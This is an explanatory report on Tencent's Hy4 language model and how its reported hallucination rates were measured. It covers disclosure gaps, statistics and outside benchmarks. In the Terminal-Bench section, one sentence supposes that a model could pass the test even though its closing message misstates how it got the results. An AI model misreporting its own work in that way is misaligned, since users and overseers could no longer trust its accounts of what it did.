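# The fall in Hy4's hallucination rate between its preview and its final release

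## What Tencent released and the figures it gave

Hy4 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and then writes text of its own. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, released an early version, Hy4 preview, on 28 August 2026 and the final version on 4 November 2026. Models of this kind sometimes hallucinate, which means they state false things as confidently as true ones. Tencent reported that in its own tests the hallucination rate fell from 12.95% for the preview to 7.2% for the final version.

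### The model and its two releases

When Tencent (2026) announced the preview, it said the model had 770 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The model uses only 49 billion of them, about 6%, to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Its design, a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into smaller networks and sends each token through a few of them, so the model needs far less computation than its full size would suggest. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, exceeds one million tokens. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, called this a big step up from Hy3, Tencent's July 2026 model, which had 295 billion parameters and a context window of 256,000 tokens. The preview worked with text only.

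Hy4 is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights, or parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Outsiders can only send requests to a closed model, which stays on its developer's computers. The Hy4 preview alone is a download of 1.56 terabytes by Willison's figure, too large for a home user to run, but a laboratory with the hardware can keep a fixed copy of each version and test the two side by side. This allows outsiders to check Tencent's hallucination figures, which come from the company's own tests.

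Tencent opened the preview's weights on the day of its release. For the final version, its November press release promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days", and both came out on 20 November, sixteen days after the launch. A system card describes how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. The final model has the same 770 billion parameters as the preview, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The weights can be downloaded from GitHub, Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitCode, according to *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Tencent also published a compressed version and a base model, which is the model before post-training, the stage in which examples and rewards shape how a model answers.

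The system card seems to be mainly a safety document. 凤凰网 said it covers safety evaluation methods, results and known risks, and TechNode called it a safety evaluation card. Neither outlet mentioned hallucination figures in the card. Tencent had tied its open-source plans to cybersecurity and biological safety in the launch text.

The final version of Hy4 added the ability to interpret images and to operate a computer, through both typed commands and a graphical interface. Tencent also expanded the model's training, according to *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026). The intended uses listed in *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布* (杨, 2026) include visual and computer tasks, game development, finance, office work, scientific research and long-term personal assistance.

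The harm that false statements could do is clearest in office work. Tencent built Hy4 into WorkBuddy, its assistant for workplace tasks, and connected WorkBuddy to WeCom, its messaging service for companies, so the model can draw on an employee's chats, emails, documents, calendar and meetings. According to Tencent, it tracks the history of several projects at once, identifies unfinished tasks, flags meetings that need preparation and monitors deadlines. An employee who relies on this information may never reopen the original emails, so an invented deadline could go unnoticed until somebody acts on it.

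### Hallucinations, unsupported assumptions and agents

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. For example, a model might say that a museum closes at six o'clock on Sunday when the museum does not open on Sundays. It might also summarize a landlord's letter and include a moving-out date that appears nowhere in the letter, which would be a hallucination even if the landlord later chose that date. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Xi'an Jiaotong University, covers both cases by defining hallucinations as outputs that are logically coherent yet "contradict reality or deviate from context".

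A hallucination rate is the share of a set of answers or claims that graders judge to be hallucinated. The set differs from test to test, so two hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

Tencent used the English term "unsupported assumption" for something a model takes as given without evidence. For example, a traveller asks for a train to Newport, and the model picks the Newport in Wales without asking which one the traveller means. Tencent's figure covers errors that such assumptions cause, so it would presumably exclude a guess that turned out to be right. Unsupported assumptions partly overlap with hallucinations, because a model that presents its guess as an established fact has also made a statement without support. But an assumption can also lead a model to choose the wrong train or spreadsheet formula without writing a false sentence that a reader could catch.

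An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and building on its own earlier output. An agent asked to arrange a weekend away might look up trains, choose a hotel near the station, work out the cost and put the plan in a calendar. If it misreads the arrival time, the hotel booking and the calendar entry will be based on the wrong time. Hy4's office functions mostly work this way, so a change in its hallucination rate could matter more than it would for a model that only answers single questions.

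### What the press release claims

Tencent's English press release gives the hallucination figures in one sentence, at the end of a long passage on office and financial work. The passage begins with WorkBuddy, on which Tencent reported an average score of 83.18, a pass rate of 96.15% and first place in nine of twelve scenarios within the mainland Chinese market. It then turns to finance, for which Tencent had trained the model on thousands of specialised workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks, covering fund research, securities analysis and quantitative investment.

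For finance, Tencent ran a blind evaluation with Tencent Financial Technology and 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions. About 70% of the participants had more than five years in the industry. Across 579 tasks, Hy4 scored 3.04, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68. The financial AI company Rabyte ran a separate benchmark for investment research agents, on which Hy4 scored 12.03 percentage points higher than the preview.

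Tencent then wrote that it had introduced a search optimisation to make the model more useful "across financial and other workplace scenarios". The optimisation was meant to help the model find current information, combine several sources and check that facts agree. Tencent reported that in "internal evaluations" the hallucination rate fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, and errors caused by unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. Internal evaluations are tests that a developer runs on its own model, with its own questions and grading.

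Tencent gave the figures for work in which the model searches for information and reports what it finds, especially in finance and other office jobs. A model could improve a great deal at that and still guess as freely as before when it answers from memory. The sentence giving the figures also omits the number of questions, a description of the graders and any rival model's result, all of which accompany the finance scores. The preview's 23.1% rate for errors from assumptions is higher than its 12.95% rate for all hallucinations, so the assumption errors cannot be a subset of the hallucinations in the same set of answers.

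News coverage did not always mention that the 7.2% figure came from Tencent's own tests. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber ran the headline *Tencent, yapay zekada halüsinasyon oranını yüzde 7,2'ye indirdi* (roughly, "Tencent cut the hallucination rate in AI to 7.2%"). Someone who saw only the headline could easily think the rate applies to whatever one asks the model.

### The second pair of figures

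On the day of the launch, 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4正式版来了* (2026) reported a different pair of hallucination rates, 15.76% for the preview and 5.45% for the final model. It attributed the figures to Tencent and said they came from a search test that the company had built itself. The same sentence reports a fall from 23.1% to 5.6% in errors that come from guessing. The English press release gives the same percentages for unsupported assumptions, so "guessing" and "unsupported assumptions" look like two translations of one measure.

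| Measure | Hy4 preview | Hy4 | Fall in percentage points | Fall in proportion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, press-release figures | 12.95% | 7.2% | 5.75 | 44% | Tencent |
| Hallucination rate, second pair of figures | 15.76% | 5.45% | 10.31 | 65% | 凤凰网 |
| Errors from unsupported assumptions | 23.1% | 5.6% | 17.5 | 76% | Tencent and 凤凰网 |

By the press-release figures, a thousand graded items would contain about 130 hallucinations from the preview and 72 from the final model. That is a 44% fall in the rate, or 5.75 percentage points, which means about six fewer hallucinations per hundred items. The remaining 7.2% is about one item in fourteen.

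It is unclear why the hallucination rates in the 凤凰网 report and the press release differ while the figures for guessing match. The 凤凰网 report gives a higher rate for the preview than the press release does, and a lower rate for the final model. Grading the same answers more or less strictly would normally move both rates in the same direction, so two different sets of questions would explain the difference more easily. Tencent may have run more than one search test, or changed the test between drafts of its launch text. An error in one of the texts would also explain the difference.

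The order of publication does not settle the matter. 凤凰网 published at 13:27 Beijing time. Tencent put the English announcement on its own site at 16:06 and edited the page about five and a half hours later (Tencent, 2026). The page's time stamps do not show what changed, and the edit could have been as small as a corrected link, so they are not evidence that Tencent replaced one pair of figures with the other.

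The press-release figures should come first because Tencent published them itself, while 15.76% and 5.45% come from a news report. The press-release figures make the final model look somewhat worse, since 7.2% is about a third higher than 5.45%, and they show a much smaller improvement. Combining the starting rate from one source with the final rate from the other gives a fall that nobody has reported.

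### Other rates that Tencent has reported

Tencent had made a very similar claim four months earlier. When it released the final version of Hy3 on 6 July 2026, it reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.5% to 5.4% since the preview of late April, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy3正式发布* (2026). That is a fall of 7.1 points, or 57%. The rate of common-sense errors halved over the same period, from 25.4% to 12.7%.

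The hallucination rates for Hy3 and Hy4 do not show a trend in either direction because they do not come from a common test. 凤凰网 listed the Hy3 figures under product experience, whereas the Hy4 figures come from a search test, and questions drawn from ordinary use of a product may be easier or harder than questions written to test search. If the rates were comparable, Hy3 would have finished at 5.4%, the much larger Hy4 preview would have started at 12.95%, and the final Hy4, at 7.2%, would still hallucinate more than the model it replaced. That pattern is possible if Tencent releases each new preview before doing the work that lowers the rate.

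In December Tencent used the term "hallucination rate" for yet another quantity. It had tested Hy4 and six other models on 140 open problems in mathematics, and 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4数学推理轨迹* (2026) gave Hy4's rate as 9.5%. Here the rate is clearly defined as the share of wrong answers among the problems that a model claimed to have solved. The rate was 14.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hy4 described its proof as incomplete for 95.7% of the problems it failed to solve. The 9.5% has no bearing on whether the rate in office work is 7.2% or 5.45%, because a wrong proof of an open problem is a very different failure from a wrong figure in a market summary.

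## How hallucination rates are measured and what Tencent disclosed

Some of the choices testers make when measuring a hallucination rate can change the result by more than 5.75 points, the difference between the Hy4 preview and the final model in Tencent's press release.

### From a question to a percentage

Testers start by choosing questions, and hard questions produce more hallucinations than easy ones. Almost any model can name the capital of France, but many would struggle to name the third-largest shareholder of a small company.

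Developers can take hard test questions from mistakes that users have reported, but this can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question wrong half the time, and its developer collects 100 such questions that it has just failed. If the developer asks the same model those questions again, it will get about 50 right. A new version that is no better would also get about 50 right, but comparing that result with the original 100 failures would make it look like an improvement.

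Testers then decide whether the model may search or must answer from memory. If it may search, the result also depends on the search tool and on what the web contained that day. To compare two versions fairly, testers can give both the same tool and a fixed collection of pages.

The settings used to collect the answers can also affect the measured rate. The model card for the early version, Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, recommends a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0.9 the model can easily give different answers to the same question, so a careful tester asks each question more than once. The preview also reasons at length before it answers unless the user turns this off. If a tester ran one version with reasoning and the other without, part of any difference in the rates would come from that setting.

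Some testers grade each answer as a whole, and others grade each claim in it. Suppose someone asks a model whether a company raised its dividend last year. The model replies that the company raised it by 8%, that the dividend is now 54 pence, and that it has gone up every year since 2015. If only the last claim is false, a tester who counts answers records one hallucination in one answer, and a tester who counts claims records one in three claims.

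The difference grows with the length of the answers. Suppose 1,000 answers contain ten claims each, and 7.2% of the claims, or 720, are false. If the false claims are spread at random, a user would encounter at least one in more than half of the answers. If they are clustered, as few as 72 answers might contain any.

Either people or another model can grade the answers. People who know the subject are slow and expensive, while a grading model can get through thousands of answers in an afternoon but makes mistakes. Those mistakes can distort the measured improvement even when the error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 3% of sound answers. If the true hallucination rate fell from 11.4% to 4.8%, the measured rate would fall from 12.9% to 7.2%, a reduction of 44% instead of the real 58%. A grader that was more lenient with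 one version's writing style could instead exaggerate the improvement.

### Recalled facts and supplied documents

Some tests check whether a model's statements are factually true. Others give the model a document and check whether its answer stays within the text. Jiang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested 37 Chinese and American models both ways and published the results in Chinese as *警惕 AI“信口开河”*. HKU Business School announced the results in *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-5 ranked first. The models are now old, but the questions still illustrate the difference between the two kinds of test well.

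To test for what they called factual hallucinations, Jiang and colleagues asked models for information, sometimes including falsehoods or contradictions in the questions. One question included a complaint about an iPhone bought in 2000, seven years before the first iPhone went on sale. A model agreed that the phone had been poor and recommended an "iPhone 2" from 2001. Another question asked which day of the week Chinese New Year fell on in 2020. The answer was Saturday, but a model correctly applied a weekday formula to the wrong date, 4 February, and answered Tuesday. When asked to add three references to a paragraph about privacy, a model invented all three.

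The faithfulness questions needed no outside knowledge. In one, the model had to read an article about a history of Chinese gold and silver objects and judge the statement that excavated pieces fall far short of the written records in number but surpass them in value and significance. The article never compares their value, but a model accepted the statement and cited a passage that only explains why the pieces are useful. Other questions tested whether the model followed instructions, such as writing a short essay in which the Chinese character for "tree" appears exactly three times. Many testers would not call a fourth "tree" a hallucination, because it breaks the instruction without telling the reader anything false.

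Jiang and colleagues scored 37 models out of 100 for avoiding hallucinations about facts and out of 100 for avoiding hallucinations of faithfulness. Each model's final score matches the average of the two. All 37 did better on faithfulness than on facts. OpenAI's o3 got 49 for facts and 100 for faithfulness, for a final score of 75. xAI's Grok 4 got 71 and 80, for a final score of 76. Despite their similar final scores, o3 was the better choice for summarising contracts and Grok 4 for answering questions about history. An older Tencent model, Hunyuan-T1, got 49 for facts and 80 for faithfulness.

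The faithfulness scores are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test has 25 right-or-wrong questions worth four points each. If so, Hunyuan-T1, which scored 80, answered only one more question correctly than Hunyuan-TurboS, which scored 76.

The search test that 凤凰网 reported for Hy4 would combine the two kinds of failure, because the model has to find documents itself and then report what they contain. Suppose it finds an old web page with last year's interest rate and repeats the figure accurately. A grader who compares the answer with the page would pass it, but one who looks up the current rate would mark it as a hallucination. Either standard would fit the aims of Tencent's search optimisation, and Tencent did not say which one its graders applied.

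### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It answers 700 correctly, gives a wrong answer to 72 and abstains on the other 228, which means that it says it does not know. A tester can now report three different hallucination rates:

- 72 wrong answers out of all 1,000 questions make 7.2%.
- 72 out of the 772 questions that the model attempted make 9.3%.
- 72 out of the 300 questions that it did not answer correctly make 24%.

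Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, would report 24%. On AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which the model abstained. The blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2* gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with a rate of 94%, which means that it abstained on only about 6% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

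A model with a 94% hallucination rate can still answer most questions correctly. If it got 90% of questions right and gave wrong answers to 94% of the rest, it would be wrong on 9.4% of all questions. The Hacker News commenter aesthesia similarly pointed out that the rate covers only questions the model can't answer correctly, so it is not the chance of a hallucination in everyday use. That chance also depends on how often the model can't answer correctly and on whether people ask it questions like those in the test.

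A model can lower all three rates by abstaining more often. The table shows the original model, two versions of it that abstain more often, and a better-informed model that rarely abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 72 | 228 | 7.2% | 9.3% | 24% |
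| More cautious | 700 | 36 | 264 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 12% |
| Very cautious | 650 | 20 | 330 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Better informed | 850 | 60 | 90 | 6.0% | 6.6% | 40% |

The more cautious model has learned nothing new. It has replaced 36 wrong answers with admissions of ignorance, which halves two of the rates and nearly halves the third. This is a real improvement for anyone who would have acted on those answers. The very cautious model has the lowest rates in the table and answers 50 fewer questions correctly than the original, so its users have lost something as well. A model that abstained on everything would have a rate of zero by two of the three methods and would be useless. (By the remaining method there is no rate, since it attempted nothing.)

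The better-informed model gets more questions right than the original and fewer wrong, yet its hallucination rate by the Artificial Analysis method is 40%, compared with 24% for the original. It has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but when it reaches one, it more often gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The 40% figure is useful for judging how the model handles those gaps, and the 6% figure for estimating how many wrong answers to expect.

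Tencent's 7.2% could come from any of these methods. If Tencent divided by all questions, the final model gave 72 wrong answers per thousand questions. If it used Artificial Analysis's method and the model got 70% of the questions right, the model gave about 22 wrong answers per thousand. Tencent's announcement didn't include the number of right answers or abstentions, which would show which method it used. Without those numbers, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from better answers and how much from abstaining more often.

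### What Tencent has published about its test

The table compares what Tencent said at the launch, including company statements that 凤凰网 reported, with what an outsider would need to know to repeat the test.

| Part of the test | What Tencent said | What an outsider would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | They come from a search test that Tencent built | The subjects, the difficulty, and whether Tencent picked questions that the preview had failed |
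| Sample size | Nothing | The number of questions, and whether Tencent counted answers or claims |
| Grader | The evaluations were internal | Whether people or a model did the grading, and how often the graders were wrong |
| Search setting | The model searched, to judge by the test's name | Whether it used the live web, and whether both versions had the same search tool |
| Model settings | Nothing | The temperature and the reasoning mode |
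| Abstentions | Nothing | How many there were, and whether they counted towards the total |
| Baseline | It was the Hy4 preview | The date of the version tested |

Tencent's disclosure leaves an especially important gap about the search tool. Tencent gave the hallucination figures directly after describing its search optimisation. If the preview ran with the old search system and the final model with the new one, part of the fall is due to the search system, and anyone who uses the downloaded weights with a different search engine may not get that part of the improvement.

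The baseline is uncertain because the preview changed after its release. Tencent updated it on 7 September, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元：Hy4 preview 模型升级* (2026), so "Hy4 preview" could refer to the late August model or the September update. The two may hallucinate at different rates, and using the worse one as the baseline would make the improvement look larger. Testing the preview in August and the final model in November would have the same effect if the search tool had improved in between.

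Tencent often gives more detail about its other tests. For the preview, it reported a blind comparison in which 163 of its own experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks, and it gave the shares of wins, ties and losses against two rival models. The launch announcement for the final version specifies 123 tasks in seven disciplines for a test of scientific research. When Tencent released Hy3 in July, 凤凰网 reported that 270 experts had blind-tested the model on real work, but the outlet's report gave no sample size for the fall in Hy3's hallucination rate. There is no obvious commercial reason to withhold the number of questions in a hallucination test, since the number alone would not help a competitor. Tencent may have left it out because it thought the number would not interest readers of a press release.

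The preview's model card, available in August, gives no hallucination rate and describes no hallucination test. In a passage on known limitations, Tencent warned that the preview spent too long reasoning through complex tasks and checked its own work too much. It did not mention false or unsupported statements there, although it presented these limitations as only some of the known problems. Tencent later gave the preview's hallucination rate as 12.95% or 15.76%.

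The final version's system card focuses on safety, so it is unlikely to include details of an office search test. TechNode also listed deployment instructions and resources for further training alongside the final weights, but no questions for testing hallucination.

Outsiders can test the open weights on their own questions to see whether the final model hallucinates less than the preview, but they cannot confirm the 7.2% figure without Tencent's questions and grading rules.

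### What the 23.1% could be a percentage of

The rate of errors caused by unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. Because 23.1% is higher than either hallucination rate given for the preview, these errors cannot all be included in the hallucination rate unless the two rates are calculated from different totals.

The 23.1% could be a share of hallucinations, in which case unsupported assumptions caused 23.1% of the preview's hallucinations and 5.6% of the final model's. Multiplying each share by that model's hallucination rate would then give the percentage of all its answers that contain this kind of hallucination.

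| Percentage of all answers | Preview, press-release figures | Final, press-release figures | Preview, second pair | Final, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations from unsupported assumptions | 3.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Other hallucinations | 10.0% | 6.8% | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| All hallucinations | 12.95% | 7.2% | 15.76% | 5.45% |

If the press-release figures are right, Tencent nearly eliminated hallucinations caused by assumptions and reduced the rest by about a third. Most of the remaining hallucinations would then have other causes, such as misreading a page or misremembering a fact. The second pair of figures would mean that those other hallucinations fell by much more, about 58%.

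Alternatively, 23.1% may be an error rate from a separate test, perhaps one made of requests with missing information, such as a request to compare this year's sales with last year's in a spreadsheet that has two columns for last year. A good assistant would ask which column to use, or at least state its choice. An error rate above the general hallucination rate would be unsurprising on questions designed to provoke guesses. If the test was separate, it would make no sense to combine the figures, for example by adding 7.2% and 5.6% to get a total error rate of 12.8%, because the percentages refer to different questions.

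Tencent may also have used one set of answers and counted every error caused by an assumption, including those with no false statement. These errors would then overlap with the hallucinations by an unknown amount, and adding the two counts would count some answers twice.

The wording suggests that the figure is a separate error rate. 凤凰网 wrote 因猜测产生的错误率, "the rate of errors arising from guessing", and a writer who meant a share of hallucinations would probably have phrased it differently. Tencent had also reported two such measures together for Hy3, a hallucination rate and a common-sense error rate about twice as high. If both rates used the same total, those common-sense errors could not all have been hallucinations either.

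There is some evidence for a share of hallucinations in the decimals. Hallucinations come in whole numbers, so a small test can produce only certain percentages, just as 25 questions can produce only multiples of four. No test with fewer than 165 items can give a rate that rounds to 15.76%. With 330 answers from each version, the whole set of figures in the 凤凰网 report comes out exactly:

- The preview hallucinates in 52 of 330 answers (15.76%), and assumptions cause 12 of the 52 (23.1%).
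- The final model hallucinates in 18 of 330 answers (5.45%), and an assumption causes 1 of the 18 (5.6%).

Four unrelated percentages would be somewhat unlikely to fit such a small test by chance. The press-release figures fit the pattern less neatly. They are consistent with 502 answers per version only if Tencent rounded 7.17% to 7.2% but kept two decimals for the preview's 12.95%.

This is suggestive at best, because a separate test of 108 questions, with 25 errors from the preview and 6 from the final model, would also give 23.1% and 5.6%. Any set of percentages will fit a large enough test, and the calculation fails if Tencent averaged several runs or gave partial marks. Both sources also list the same 23.1% and 5.6% next to different hallucination rates. Two different tests are unlikely to produce the same shares for both versions, so if these are shares of hallucinations, they probably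 belong with only one of the two pairs of rates. Tencent could settle the question by stating the total.

### How many answers it takes to rule out chance

Two equally good models can get different hallucination rates on a small test simply because one of them was luckier. Statisticians usually call a difference distinguishable from chance at the 95% level when luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose that both versions answered the same number of questions, *n*, and that every answer was independent of the others. If *p*₁ is the preview's rate and *p*₂ the final model's, the smallest *n* that meets the standard is roughly

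*n* = 1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The part in square brackets measures how much the two rates would vary from one sample to the next, and 1.96 is the multiplier for the 95% level. For the press-release figures, the bracket is 0.1127 + 0.0668, or 0.1795, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0033. The formula then shows that Tencent would have needed about 209 answers from each version.

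| Measure | Fall | Answers per version at which the reported fall is distinguishable from chance | Answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-release figures | 12.95% to 7.2% | about 210 | about 430 |
| Second pair of figures | 15.76% to 5.45% | 67 | about 140 |
| Unsupported assumptions | 23.1% to 5.6% | 29 | about 60 |

The last column is more useful for planning a new test. Even if the true rates were exactly 12.95% and 7.2%, a test with 210 answers per version would fail to meet the standard about half the time, because the measured difference would be smaller than the true difference about as often as it would be larger.

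None of these numbers is large, and a company that had professionals grade 579 finance tasks probably collected at least 210 answers. But the percentages in the press release don't prove it, because a test with as few as 139 items could have produced them. On a test of that size, 18 hallucinations would give 12.95% and 10 would give 7.2%, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 12.8 points to a rise of 1.3 points. With 500 answers per version, the fall would be between about 2.0 and 9.5 points, and with 1,000, between about 3.1 and 8.4. The second pair of rates is safer, because the smallest test that could produce it has 165 items, well above the 67 needed.

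The figure of 29 answers for unsupported assumptions is too low. In 29 answers each, the preview would make about seven such errors and the final model about two, and the formula is unreliable for counts this small. An exact calculation shows that two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 14% of the time. If 23.1% and 5.6% are instead shares of hallucinations, Tencent would need 29 hallucinations from each version. At a rate of 7.2%, the final model would have to answer about 400 questions to produce that many.

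Assuming that answers are independent could make the estimate of the required sample size too high or too low. If both versions answered the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question and will often need fewer questions, because each question's difficulty affects both versions. If Tencent counted claims instead of answers, it would need more of them, because ten claims in one answer may all be wrong for the same reason, such as a misread web page. 210 claims from 21 answers therefore provide much less evidence than 210 separate answers.

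## What outside tests show about Hy4

Outside testers have found that the final Hy4 completes more tasks than the preview, but none appears to have published hallucination rates for both versions, which would be needed to check the fall that Tencent reported.

### The missing Artificial Analysis result

An outside measurement of Hy4's hallucination rate would most likely come from AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge. The company already tracks Hy4, and by mid-November it was recommending the model on its page for the older Hy3. AA-Omniscience is also one of nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index, a general score for comparing models, so a full index score for Hy4 would require an AA-Omniscience result.

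Artificial Analysis (2025) designed AA-Omniscience to discourage guessing. On many tests a wrong answer loses no points, so a model gains by attempting every question. AA-Omniscience instead uses a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the 2025 results, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

The best models now do much better, although they still differ widely in how often they guess. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis also reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Each rate is a percentage of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

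For some models, we can work out from the published figures what share of questions each model got right, got wrong or declined. If *a* is the share of right answers and *h* the hallucination rate, the net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*). Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly. The same method works for Opus 5.5, which has a net score of 48. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, so its hallucination rate must be about 69%.

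| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

Tencent's 7.2% cannot be placed in this ranking because it is unclear which questions it is a share of. Hy4 looks better than Gemini 4 Carbon if the 7.2% is a share of the questions that Hy4 failed to answer correctly, since the comparable figure for Gemini 4 Carbon is 11%, but worse if it is a share of all questions, since the comparable figure is then 5%.

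The tests also differ, since AA-Omniscience covers recall and Tencent's figure apparently comes from a search test. Difficulty affects scores too. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. Hy4 could therefore have a hallucination rate of 7.2% in Tencent's test and 60% on AA-Omniscience without contradiction.

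Some AA-Omniscience questions are public, so anyone able to run the open weights could fill part of this gap. Across the 86 models that Artificial Analysis compared, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points. Testing both versions of Hy4 on the public questions would show whether the final model guesses less when it answers from memory.

### Vals AI's comparison of the two versions

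Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as finance, law and programming, evaluated both versions. In its *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, the final Hy4 scored 59.35% on the Vals Index, which combines several of these tests, and the preview scored 53.21%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 8.08% to 39.39%. Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) dated the evaluation to 4 November, the day of the launch.

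A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a computer environment to work in and a script that tests the result. In an example from an earlier edition, given by the research group Epoch AI, the model receives measurements of a graphene sample and must fit curves to two peaks in the data, then write each peak's position, width, amplitude and offset to a file in a set format. Artificial Analysis counts 66 tasks in the current edition. Vals AI's percentages are consistent with three attempts at each task, which would mean 16 successes in 198 attempts for the preview and 78 for the final model, a difference too large to plausibly be luck.

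Hallucinating less could account for some of the gain, because an invented peak position would fail the test. But the model could also have improved by writing better code or recovering from failed commands, and Tencent had added computer operation to the final version. The score does not separate these causes, because a model fails whether it makes up the numbers or admits it could not read the data. If the numbers in the file are right, the model passes even if its closing message to the user misstates how it got them.

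The 6.14-point rise in the Vals Index may mostly reflect the same improvement. If Terminal-Bench made up about a fifth of the index, its 31-point gain would account for the whole rise. Vals AI's announcement doesn't give preview scores for the finance, tax and legal tests, where invented facts would do more damage.

The final model's scores on those tests are still useful for comparing it with other models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model when Vals AI tested Hy4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra has nearly the same index score as Hy4.

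| Vals AI test | Hy4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 59.35% | 62.52% | 60.17% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 39.39% | 63.64% | 49.49% |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | 64.70% | 61.49% | 55.96% |
| Earnings Modeling Bench v1.1 | 66.18% | 70.00% | 73.33% |
| Tax Agent Bench | 34.40% | 24.87% | 15.17% |
| Legal Research Bench | 41.35% | 37.50% | 25.96% |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 (legal work) | 12.50% | 11.67% | 1.67% |

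Hy4 did better than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the finance agent, tax and legal tests but worse on earnings models. These results partly support Tencent's blind evaluation, in which finance professionals preferred Hy4's work to Kimi's.

GPT-6.1 Terra's low legal and tax scores show that these columns don't measure honesty. Vals AI found that Terra often declined to commit to a conclusion even when the facts supported one. Vals AI's graders look for required statements, so an answer without them loses points whether the model said something false or said too little. If Tencent had lowered Hy4's hallucination rate by making the model more cautious, some of these scores could have gone down.

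Omissions can be a much bigger problem than false statements. In Vals AI's Financial Coaching Bench, models advise a simulated client on a household money problem, and graders mark the advice against a checklist. About 95% of the failed items were advice that the model had left out or given only in part, so a model could stop hallucinating altogether and barely improve its score.

Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that would come closer to testing Tencent's claim. It uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and checks every finished document against the source documents. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The final score would still mix hallucinations with other failures, but the share of documents that failed the check would give a hallucination rate for each version of Hy4.

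The service that hosts a model can also affect its score. Vals AI reached the final Hy4 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and used a temperature of 0.9, the setting Tencent had recommended for the preview. In a separate comparison, Vals AI found that Kimi K3 scored 75.8% on legal tasks through its developer's own service and 60.6% through another host. Overall accuracy was within the margin of error for every host, so the choice of host is more of a concern for single tests than for the index. A change of host seems unlikely to have produced the jump on Terminal-Bench.

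### What users confirmed and what experts checked

Arena, a platform that evaluates AI models, has compared Hy4's preview and final version on tasks its users chose. The preview ranked 25th among agents, with a net improvement score of +1.1%, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026). The final version started in 14th place with +4.7% and later reached 13th with +5.4%, based on more than 12,000 sessions. Scores change as Arena collects data, but the gain over the preview is several times larger than the 0.7-point change in the final version's score.

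Arena breaks the result down into narrower measures. The final Hy4 scored +8.7% for tasks that users explicitly confirmed as successful, +3.8% for the balance of praise and complaints, and +5.7% for changing course when a user corrected it. It ranked 20th for the reliability of its typed commands, up from 41st for the preview. 凤凰网 listed no measure of hallucination.

User feedback would catch some hallucinations, since someone who notices an invented restaurant in a travel plan will probably complain. But a user who doesn't notice may confirm the task as a success, and the people who most need an assistant to look up facts often can't easily tell when one is wrong. A better Arena score could therefore mean that Hy4 hallucinates less, or that it hallucinates just as often but users like its work more.

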